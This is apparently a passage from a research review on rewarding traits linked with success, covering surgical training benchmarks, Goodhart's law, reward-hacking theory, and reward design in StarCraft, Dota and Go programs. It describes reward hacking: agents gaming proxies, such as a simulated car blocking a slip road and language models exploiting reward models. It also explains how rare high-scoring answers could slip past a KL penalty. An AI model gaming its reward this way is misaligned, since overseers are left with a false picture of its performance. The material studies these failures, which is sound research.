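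The paper's main theorem concerns a hypothetical procedure that takes data and a description of what people can easily change, and returns a rule that improves people whenever one exists. Suppose the designer knows which pairs of variables have a direct causal link but not which variable in each pair is the cause. For each linked pair, A and B, the designer runs the procedure to find a rule that raises B when people can change only A. If A causes B, such a rule exists and the procedure finds it. If B causes A, changing A does not affect B and the procedure reports failure. The designer can therefore find the direction of every link by running the procedure once per pair.

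Observational data generally cannot show whether a trait causes success or only accompanies it. A procedure that reliably designs good incentives must therefore use causal knowledge from another source, whether or not its makers describe it that way. The proof assumes that changing a cause can raise the average of its effect. This assumption can fail, for instance when the effect is the cause multiplied by noise that averages zero.

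The theorem leaves room for a designer to get one rule right by luck. Good incentives also remain possible, since Miller and colleagues identify no obstacle beyond the ordinary difficulty of learning causes from data. A company could introduce its rule for some randomly chosen applicants and test everyone's engineering ability a year later. The trial would give the company the causal knowledge it lacked when it wrote the rule.

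Rewarding only traits that cause success would also be a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, X causes the outcome, the outcome causes Z, and the rule rewards only Z. People may fake Z directly, but if raising X and Z together takes less effort than raising Z alone, they will do some of both, and the outcome improves. School exams arguably work like this. A mark is an effect of knowing the subject, and for most pupils studying is part of the easiest way to get a better one. Whether rewarding an effect leads to improvement depends on how hard the effect is to fake, so a rule that works for one group of learners can fail for another with better ways to fake.

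### Training surgeons to expert standards

Medical educators often check a new measure of surgical skill by seeing whether experienced surgeons score better on it than beginners. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, say that relying heavily on this comparison is a common mistake in the field. They imagine a suturing test that actually measures only sterile technique. Senior surgeons would outscore medical students because they are better at both skills, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the test measures suturing. Of 417 studies of simulation-based tests in an earlier review, 306 compared experts with novices, and 138 of those offered no other evidence. Cook and Hatala still see one use for the comparison, which is to flag a measure as probably bad when experts score no better than students.

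Trainers still turn such differences into targets. *Patient‐side performance metrics and errors in robotic surgery*, a study of the assistants who work beside the patient, recommends that trainees concentrate on the errors "where novices most differ from experts". *Training benchmarks for the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery virtual reality tasks* sets a time limit for each exercise based on the experts' average. Experts took 12 minutes to complete the whole set and novices took 33. The experts' speed is probably mostly an effect of their skill, and a trainee can get closer to it by rushing. The benchmark guards against this by also requiring the experts' median score.

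Training to these targets may work despite Cook and Hatala's objection, since a badly validated measure may still capture something that matters. Randomised trials can test directly whether it works, and many of them study proficiency-based progression, in which trainees must reach a benchmark derived from experts' performance before they move on. For an exercise in stitching chicken tissue with a surgical robot, *Development and validation of objective performance metrics for robot-assisted basic surgical skills* sets the benchmark at fewer than 10 errors and no critical ones, meaning errors that would directly endanger a patient or do irreversible harm.

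Puliatti, Rodriguez Peñaranda and colleagues (2026), in *Randomised trial on the economic impact of proficiency‐based progression*, report on 47 medical students who learned a similar exercise under four programmes. All the students in the three programmes that trained with the experts' metrics reached the benchmark, compared with 58 percent in the fourth, where experienced surgeons taught in the traditional way. Students in the full benchmark programme needed about six attempts on average, and the traditionally taught students needed 15. But the benchmark was also the measure of success, and the traditional group had not trained on its metrics. The result is good evidence that students can learn to meet the standard, but provides little evidence about whether patients would benefit.

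Mascheroni, Stockburger and colleagues (2026), in *From simulator to patient*, followed up a trial that had randomly assigned 30 early-career doctors to one of two simulator courses in implanting pacemakers and similar devices. The courses had the same content, but one required trainees to reach an expert benchmark to advance. Twenty-one of the doctors then reported on their next two routine operations. Those from the benchmark course departed from the experts' agreed technique in 5.8 percent of steps, compared with 14.4 percent for the others.

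The doctors reported on their own performance, nine sent no reports, and a departure from agreed technique is not a complication. One item on the list, whether a supervisor had to step in, is closer to an outcome. This happened in 2 of 20 operations by the benchmark group and 7 of 22 by the other group. Mascheroni and colleagues report that a meta-analysis of randomised trials of such training also found 60 percent fewer performance errors.

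A physical test can avoid this circularity. *Benchmark Development for Fundamental Arthroscopic Skills Using a Simulation-Based Training Program* describes a randomised trial in which 44 orthopaedic residents learned to tie surgical knots and a device tested whether the knots held. Among residents who trained to a benchmark set by faculty surgeons, 11 percent of knots failed, half the faculty's rate of 22 percent. A knot that holds is nearly the outcome itself, so the measured trait could differ little from success.

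Results on real patients are more mixed. *Virtual reality training improves operating room performance* (2002) reports a trial with 16 surgical residents, half of whom practised on a simulator until they reached levels set by experienced surgeons. According to *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence during surgical training*, the residents who practised later made significantly fewer errors in a real operation than the others. The others had no simulator practice, so the trial cannot separate the effect of training to the experienced surgeons' level from the effect of practising at all.

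*Transferability of Simulation-Based Training in Laparoscopic Surgeries* reviews 18 randomised trials that assessed trainees in the operating theatre. In one, on hernia repair, simulation training led to fewer complications and shorter hospital stays. In another, novices trained on a simulator steered the camera better than a control group when tested on the simulator, but the difference was not significant in the operating theatre.

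*Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills* (Vermylen, Cohen and Cook, 2025), the most recent meta-analysis, found that requiring trainees to demonstrate competence had a large effect on measured skill and small, favourable effects on practice and on patients. The smaller effects could mean that the experts' metrics mix causes of good surgery with traits that only accompany it. But a patient's recovery also depends on much besides the surgeon's technique, so the effect on patients would be smaller even if every metric were causal.

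Experts make few errors, but rewarding low error rates during training can favor the less effective of two courses. In *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*, Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned emergency medicine residents to three versions of a one-hour course on reading head scans. One group answered hard questions about each scan before seeing the explanation, another answered easy questions first, and a third went straight to the explanation. The hard-question group got 51 percent of the training questions wrong and the easy-question group 16 percent. In later testing, all three groups scored about 75 percent on familiar kinds of scan. On unfamiliar kinds, the hard-question group scored 61 percent, the easy-question group 45 percent and the explanation-only group 41 percent.

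Aliaga and colleagues estimate that the number of errors explains 87 percent of the advantage of hard questions over easy ones. That estimate is weaker than the comparison of test scores because the experimenters randomly assigned the questions but not the errors. The hard questions also asked for more detail, such as the type of bleeding and its location, and residents may have learned from looking for that detail whether or not they answered correctly.

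## What happens to the link between trait and success under optimisation?

Suppose a designer has studied failures as well as successes, and a randomised trial has shown that a trait causes success. The trial measured the effect only at the levels of the trait it tested. Training then pushes the learner to show as much of the trait as it can, and the link can weaken or reverse as the trait increases.

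This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern in the data tends to break down once someone relies on it to control the results. The better-known wording is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which it can happen:

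| Variant | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a trait also selects for whatever else raises it, such as luck | A team drafts basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | The relation at extreme values of the trait differs from the one at ordinary values | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Someone changes the trait in a way that does not carry over to the outcome | A teacher raises marks by altering them |
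| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the designer's reliance on the trait | In a story about colonial India, people breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The causal variant is the confounding problem again. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length in language models. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better. The regressional and extremal variants can occur even when the trait does cause success.

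### When the relation stays the same

Measure the trait T and the outcome Y in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose they are jointly normal with correlation r. Then

Y = r·T + √(1 − r²)·e

where e is standard normal and independent of T. A designer who picks the candidate with the highest T expects e to be zero, because T contains no information about it. The expected outcome is therefore r times the expected maximum of T. Among 1,000 candidates the expected maximum is 3.24, so with r = 0.5 the chosen candidate should be about 1.6 standard deviations above average on the outcome. Choosing by the outcome itself would have given 3.24.

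This is disappointing but not harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat and recommends "just use Bayes", which here means multiplying the trait by r before predicting the outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant say this form cannot be avoided. Both are right, because the correction gives the designer an accurate expectation but the same candidate still ranks first. The correction changes the choice only if the trait predicts the outcome more reliably for some candidates than for others.

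Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the jointly normal case benign. As the designer raises the cut-off on the trait, the average outcome of those above it keeps rising, even though range restriction drives the correlation between trait and outcome in that group towards zero. With r = 0.5, the top 1 percent by trait average 1.33 standard deviations above the mean on the outcome, and the correlation within that group is 0.18. For the top 0.1 percent, the figures are 1.68 and 0.15.

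### When more of the trait does harm

Now suppose that the outcome depends on the trait t in this way:

outcome = t − 0.1t²

The trait might be the number of hard training sessions a week, and every performer the designer has observed does between 0 and 4. (The numbers are invented.)

| t | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0 | −20 |

The outcome rises throughout the observed range. If the performers are spread evenly over that range, a straight line fits them with a correlation of 0.99 and predicts an outcome of 12.3 at t = 20. A learner that earns a point for each unit of t is still rewarded for increasing t beyond 5.

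The trait causes success here, and the sample includes everyone who tried. The designer's mistake is to assume that the upward line continues. The bend would be hard to see in real data. If each outcome also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the designer needs about nine performers to put the upward slope two standard errors above zero, but about 280 to do the same for the bend.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general pattern, in which people fit a simple formula because the terms it omits are small in the observed range, and selection then moves to where those terms are large. In other cases the formula is correct throughout the observed range, but the underlying process changes beyond it. For example, the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which no amount of data from within that layer would reveal.

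This makes training on the reward more dangerous than selection. A designer who hired the performer with the most training sessions would get someone at t = 4, who does well. Training on the reward can produce t = 20, just as Tien and colleagues' reaching robot learned to spin its joints far faster than in any recorded run.

### Rare but enormous errors

Selection can also fail without any bend in the relation. Suppose a program scores answers, and its scores normally have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. One answer in 10,000, good or bad, sets off a bug that adds somewhere between 100 and 10,000 standard deviations to its score. The table shows the expected quality of the top-scoring answer:

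| Answers to choose from | Without the bug | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 2.20 | 0.00 |

With 100,000 answers, the winner is almost certainly one that set off the bug, and its quality is only average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results about selecting for ever higher scores, where a score is the sum of true value and an independent error. If true value has no upper limit and extreme errors are rare enough, as they are with a normal distribution, the expected true value of the highest scorers rises without limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the highest scorers falls back to the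 population average, because an extremely high score is then much more likely to come from an extreme error than from high true value.

Developers who train language models on human judgements usually add a penalty to prevent this. They subtract a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's choices differ from those of the model it started as. If P and Q are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to each answer, the divergence is

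KL = Σ P · log(P/Q)

Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty. Suppose an answer from the original model scores above x with probability 1/x³. A new model copies the original 99 percent of the time, and otherwise gives an answer that scores above 1,000. Its average score rises by about 15, but its divergence from the original is only 0.15. If it instead copies the original except for one answer in 100,000, which scores above a million, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence falls to 0.0003. The answers don't have to be any better in either case.

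Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, which score answers. They found that the scores were roughly normal in most tests and that the tails looked light. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A language model that used the best of these one time in 100 would have a divergence of about 13 and raise its average score by less than 0.03.

Even when errors have light tails, stricter selection can stop improving quality if the errors depend on quality. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, the scoring program makes large errors on ordinary answers and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go to ordinary answers whose scores were raised by error, so past a certain point stricter selection no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence of this kind explains why quality fell under heavy optimisation in the experiments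 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

When the errors depend on the outcome, selecting on the trait can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong form by making large errors most likely when the outcome is poor. Hard enough selection then drives the outcome towards its lowest possible value. This might happen in a sales force if staff met a target for calls by cutting every conversation short. The outcome falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because an error of a given size then requires a poorer outcome.

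### Can a proxy be safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy can never lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy's expected value but lowers the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone.

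That changes if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the attic-and-bedroom proxy and a true reward of 1. Cleaning only the attic half the time, and nothing otherwise, earns an average of 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

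The condition is so strict because expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, so a mixture of two policies scores between them. If a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy must be best on both rewards and some policy worst on both. Each reward can then be rescaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose another policy scores 0.6 on the true reward and 0.4 on the proxy. Tossing a fair coin at the start to choose between the best and worst policies scores 0.5 on both. Switching to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, which contradicts the assumption that the proxy is unhackable. A similar contradiction arises whenever a policy's two scores differ, so every policy must get the same rescaled score on both rewards, which makes them equivalent. Skalse and colleagues extend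 the result to policies that cannot remember a coin toss.

Considering only policies that score near the maximum on the proxy does not help, because that set also contains mixtures. Potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing how policies rank, does satisfy the condition.

Almost every trait-based reward is hackable by this definition, but the definition includes tiny losses and changes of policy that training would probably never make. Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked.

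The learner's capability also matters. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. They define catastrophe as falling below a threshold that an agent with no information about the world or the designer's wishes could reach. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires a reward function containing an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. The amount grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome and with the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable.

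A short list of traits contains very little information, so the result is relevant to trait-based rewards that score outcomes. It does not cover rewards for actions, such as a footballer's passes, or training by imitation. The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome does not help predict the value of another, except within groups of equally good outcomes. Real preferences are more regular, since a designer who dislikes one kind of power cut presumably dislikes most others. The amount of information a reward needs could therefore be much smaller in practice.

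Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, some reward function, optimised to some limited extent, will do better than acting with no information, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. A crude list of traits may therefore help if the learner does not optimise for it too strongly.

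### Staying close to a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a way to decide when a proxy has been optimised too far. Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with success in ordinary behaviour, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the base policy. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

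In their traffic simulation, for example, a few automated cars share a motorway and its slip road with human drivers. The true reward is short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Under normal driving, shorter commutes go with a higher average speed. But an automated car can raise the average speed by stopping on the slip road forever, which holds back the cars behind it and lets the motorway traffic move faster.

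Let both gains be relative to the base policy, and measure each in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the learner's behaviour differs from the base policy's. For each state-action pair, we divide how often the learner visits it by how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the learner's visits, minus 1.

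The proof of the bound starts by writing the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder, which has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in behaviour can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The gain in the proxy is therefore at most r times the gain in true reward, plus √((1 − r²) · χ²). Rearranging this inequality gives the bound.

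Suppose a learner keeps only the half of the base policy's behaviour that scores highest on a normally distributed proxy. Each remaining behaviour becomes twice as common, so χ² is 1, and the proxy gain is 0.80. With r = 0.9, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40. With r = 0.5, it allows a true loss of up to 0.14. If the proxy and true reward were jointly normal, the true gains would be 0.72 and 0.40. The bound is lower because it covers every relation with the same correlation, including nonlinear ones.

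The designer can therefore train a policy to maximise the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². The multiple should be √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, so a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. If the proxy's gain exceeds the penalty, the true reward must have risen. Laidlaw and colleagues show that sometimes no policy can meet this condition, even when one with a higher true reward exists.

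The usual penalty on language models compares the trained policy with the base policy only by their choice of action in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare which states the policies reach, because small changes in action can add up. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes nearly the same choices as the base policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action choices, including the KL penalty, cannot in general guarantee that the true reward improves.

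They replace KL with chi-squared because it penalises unfamiliar behaviour more heavily. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' frequencies, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. In the heavy-tailed example, the model that gave a freak answer one time in 100 had a KL divergence of 0.15. Its chi-squared divergence was about 100,000, and the square root of that, 316, outweighs a gain of 15.

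Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in the traffic and glucose simulations, in a simulated pandemic where the proxy ignored the political cost of restrictions, and on a language model. For the language model, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better:

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
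|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Without a penalty, the learner did much worse than the base policy every time. With the chi-squared penalty, it achieved 84 percent of the possible improvement in traffic and 86 percent in glucose, where the limit is the performance of the policy trained on the true reward. It achieved only 11 percent in the pandemic, where the base policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones governments had used. The best strategy was probably too different from these for the penalty to allow.

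A language model that answers a single prompt has no later states to reach, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visits. Chi-squared was still better than KL, mainly because it was more reliable. Across the five chi-squared runs, another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's 52 to 54 percent of the time. The KL runs ranged from 12 to 54 percent because one ended in reward hacking.

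These results use the best strength for each penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they had the true reward. A designer with only a proxy could easily choose the wrong strength. In traffic, setting the chi-squared penalty to a quarter of its best strength gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. The formula suggests a strength, but using it requires an estimate of r, which requires some measurements of the true outcome.

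### When the learner starts far from the experts

The natural base policy for a trait-based reward is the experts' own behaviour, since that is where the designer found the correlation. But the bound is of little use for a learner that behaves very differently from them. Suppose a novice spends 10 percent of its time in situations where experts spend 0.001 percent of theirs. This alone makes χ² about 1,000. Even with r = 0.9, the novice would have to outscore the experts on the trait by about 14 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed that it did at least as well as they do. If the novice ever enters a situation that experts never enter, χ² is infinite.

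Chess beginners often put their queen in the centre in positions that grandmasters rarely reach, so grandmasters' games are no evidence that a central queen goes with winning in those positions.

One solution is to make the learner resemble the experts before rewarding the trait. In the traffic, glucose and pandemic simulations, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a base policy by imitation and started the learner from it, so the proxy only had to improve a policy that was already competent. If the experts are close to the best possible, a learner that passes the penalised test will be too, though it will have little left to gain. If the experts are mediocre, the penalty keeps the learner close to their habits.

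The definition also allows the designer to use the learner's current behaviour as the base policy. The designer would then need to measure how the trait relates to success among novices, where the relation may be quite different. For example, novice surgeons who work faster may have more complications. The designer would also have to measure the relation again as the learner improved, because a correlation found among novices may not last either.

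## How have trait-based rewards fared in game-playing programs?

Games are a good test of trait-based rewards because a program can play millions of them and each ends with a clear result. The best example in favour of these rewards is AlphaStar, which earned extra reward for following strong players' build orders.

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies, and each sees only part of the map. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. A game takes thousands of actions, and AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

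A program that learns only from wins and losses easily gets stuck in such a game. For example, a program that already fights well with ground units might do better with aircraft, but to use them it must construct the right buildings in the right order and then learn to fight in the air. Until it can do all of that, it loses games when it tries aircraft, so training makes it try them less. DeepMind used human games mainly to get past this problem.

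### How AlphaStar used human games

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a network to predict the players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22 percent. They then fine-tuned it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. With imitation alone, the network played better than 84 percent of ranked humans.

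Reinforcement learning started from this imitator. The program received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from the imitator's.

The trait-based part used a statistic called z, which listed the first 20 buildings and units a player made in a recorded game, and which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present at any time. In training, the program often received a z drawn at random from the human games and earned "pseudo-rewards" for following it. One depended on the edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into another) between the build order in z and the program's own. Another depended on the Hamming distance (the number of entries that differ) between what was present in the human game and in the program's. Each type of pseudo-reward was active only 25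 percent of the time.

Each z came from one real game, so AlphaStar practised one opening in one game and a different opening in the next. If half of all strong players open with aircraft and half with ground troops, their average traits describe a mixed army that perhaps nobody would choose.

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human data added. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player:

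| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitator | 1020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving the imitator | 1400 |
| The same, with z | 1540 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Training that started from the imitator but let the program drift away from it gained only 84 rating points over imitation alone, and penalizing that drift added another 380. The statistic z added 140, which by the paper's rating formula means winning roughly 60 percent of games against the version without it. Not all of that gain is due to the pseudo-rewards, since the program also received z as an input.

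The comparison used one map, one race and a shortened training run. Some of the test opponents had trained to follow hand-picked human strategies, which probably favoured programs that had also practised human strategies. The comparison is good evidence that human data mattered a great deal in StarCraft, but weaker evidence that rewarding traits did.

When AlphaStar played humans online, it received no z and was free to choose its own strategy. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8 percent of players. Diego Schwimer, a professional player quoted in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), called its style "entirely its own".

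The pseudo-rewards influenced what AlphaStar practised, and it kept or dropped those behaviours partly in response to the win-loss reward. This also helps with survivorship bias, because a program that practises an opening it lacks the skill for will lose and learn to avoid it.

### The same rewards with less computing power

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, tried to repeat this at Tencent with far less computing power. Their system generated training data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. They used 309,571 human games, a similar z and the same 25 percent rule, but trained only Zerg against Zerg on one map.

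A faithful copy of AlphaStar's method did not work. In several attempts, the main program settled within days on one of two early attacks, even though its rewards encouraged it to follow many different human games.

Han and colleagues therefore put more of the variety into the main program's opponents. They fine-tuned six copies of their imitator, each on games featuring a particular unit or strategy, and used these as starting points for programs built to beat the main one. They also wrote a few rules by hand, such as preparing air defences after seeing an aircraft.

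The penalty for playing differently from the imitator also caused trouble, because the imitator was mediocre and staying close to it slowed improvement. The researchers added a second penalty, applied only in the first four minutes of each game, for playing differently from the program's own version of about 12 hours earlier. The program then improved much faster.

The resulting program won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players, though the two Masters were not playing their usual race. Han and colleagues also reviewed AlphaStar's online games and found that it had used only four types of unit in Zerg against Zerg. Training a program on many human strategies evidently does not guarantee that it will keep using them.

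### When StarCraft programs were rewarded for the score

In work that preceded AlphaStar, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) tried rewarding *StarCraft II* programs according to the game's running score, which adds up a player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings. The score correlates to some extent with winning, so a designer who studied winners would probably have included it among the traits to reward.

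Mining raised the score and losing units lowered it, but spending resources on an army left it unchanged. Most of the programs learned to leave their first workers mining and build nothing. None won a game, even against the easiest built-in opponent.

Programs rewarded only for the result did not win either. The most successful program learned to lift its buildings and move them out of range, which often prolonged the game until it ended in a draw. The experiment shows that the score was a bad reward, but not that rewarding wins would have been enough.

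The program in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) could win, which makes the paper's comparison more useful. The researchers simplified the program's choices by giving it short sequences of actions that often occurred in expert games. This is another way to use what experts have in common, but it doesn't reward the program for resembling them.

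Against an easy opponent, a higher score did not bring a proportionate increase in wins. The program could miss the best moment to attack the enemy base while it was raising its score. But against the hardest opponent that did not cheat, rewarding only the game's result also worked relatively poorly. The best reward combined the result and a time penalty with points for workers, buildings and soldiers. With this reward, the best program beat that opponent in 93 percent of games.

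### Kills, gold and towers in Dota 2

OpenAI Five relied much more on hand-chosen rewards than AlphaStar did. It played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's main building. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public. The games allowed only 17 of the 117 heroes.

It learned by playing itself, without recordings of human games. But its reward consisted mostly of what human players track to see how they are doing, according to OpenAI (2018). Members of the team chose the rewards from their own knowledge of the game and changed them little afterwards. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list them, and these are some of the main ones:

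| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Gaining one experience point | 0.002 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |

Good teams kill a lot of enemies, but the designers gave kills a negative reward to offset part of the large reward for the gold and experience that each kill also brings. Someone who weighted each trait by its own correlation with winning would have rewarded the same event several times.

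Winning doesn't dominate this table, as a barracks is worth more. Two adjustments help to explain why the program still learned to win. One multiplies every reward except the one for the result by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes played. Heroes become much more powerful during a game, and without this adjustment the program would have learned almost entirely from the late stages. It also makes winning more important as the game goes on. At the start, a hero needs about 830 gold to match the reward for a win. After 45 minutes it needs about 8,300, and a barracks is worth only 0.6.

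The other adjustment subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own, so if both teams collect gold peacefully, neither gains any net reward. The StarCraft programs lacked this adjustment and could raise their score by mining without affecting the opponent. The Dota rewards also covered more of what a team has to do to win, including destroying the towers on the way to the main building.

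OpenAI tested whether it needed these rewards. In an earlier one-on-one version of the game, a program rewarded only for winning trained about ten times more slowly than one with the full reward. It reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating of playing strength, compared with 90 for the best program with the full reward. In a small experiment with teams of five, a program rewarded only for the result reached 155, while a hand-written program scored 100. The program rewarded only for the result learned far less efficiently than one with the full reward, and it seemed to play the opening less well than the later fights.

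At least one reward was unnecessary. OpenAI had used a reward to teach its one-on-one program creep blocking, a useful trick in which a player obstructs their own side's advancing soldiers. A team member then left a two-against-two program training over a holiday, and it learned the trick without that reward.

With hand-chosen rewards of this kind, a program can still earn more from other good behaviour than from winning. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) acknowledges this problem and describes a similar reward for a simplified strategy game, with 10 points for winning and 4 for each combat unit produced, so three units are worth more than a victory. Huang (2020), in *Action Guidance*, addresses the problem by having helper programs learn from the detailed rewards while the main program learns only from the game's true reward.

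### Did human games hold chess and Go programs back?

Traditional chess programs also add up weighted features of a position, but they use the total to compare positions at the end of a search, not as a reward. Programmers have often set the weights using recorded games. The makers of Deep Thought, the forerunner of the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, used master games.

One common method converts an evaluation E, measured in pawns, into an expected result:

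expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−E/4))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The programmer looks for the weights that minimize the average squared difference between expected and actual scores.

The choice of games can distort these weights badly. In an invented example, masters who are a queen down score 40 percent, because they usually gave it up in return for some advantage, while weaker players who are a queen down score 1 percent. If the fit uses no other features, the penalty for being a queen down is 0.7 pawns in the masters' games and 8 pawns in the others. Adding features for those advantages would reduce the error, but only if the programmer thinks of them.

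Searching several moves ahead catches some of these errors. Programmers can also fit the weights to games the program plays against itself, a method used for the chess program Texel.

Results in Go bear on whether learning from experts limits how good a program can become. The original AlphaGo learned to predict human moves, then improved by playing itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any human games, beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to 0.

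That result exaggerates the harm done by human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a better search. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, since it used the same network design and learning algorithm but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. The two programs still differed in other ways, including some hand-made features that only Master used.

*Removing Skill Bias from Gaming Statistics* (2018) suggests that the earlier program learned misconceptions from human games and that self-play never removed them. The suggested cause is confounding by skill. A mediocre move looks good in the records if skilled players happen to prefer it. Self-play can have a mild form of the same problem, because a program's strength varies during training and its stronger versions may favour certain moves for no good reason.

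Human experts had evidently missed some good ideas, too. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that AlphaGo noticeably affected how experts play.

Neither AlphaGo program received reward for resembling humans, so comparing them tests the effect of starting from expert data, not the effect of trait-based rewards. The comparison shows that a program can do better without expert data when it can explore well enough alone. Two programs playing random moves in Go still finish the game, and one wins. In StarCraft, random play almost never destroys an opponent's base, which is probably why AlphaStar did so badly without human data.

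### What newer programs have changed

AlphaStar's results might suggest that programs need human examples to learn complicated strategy games. Generals.io is simpler than StarCraft but also involves hidden information and long-term planning. Players expand across a grid and try to capture the enemy's general. An earlier program for it, zero v3, imitated expert games, earned extra reward along the way and trained against several other programs. It reached the top 25 of the public rankings.

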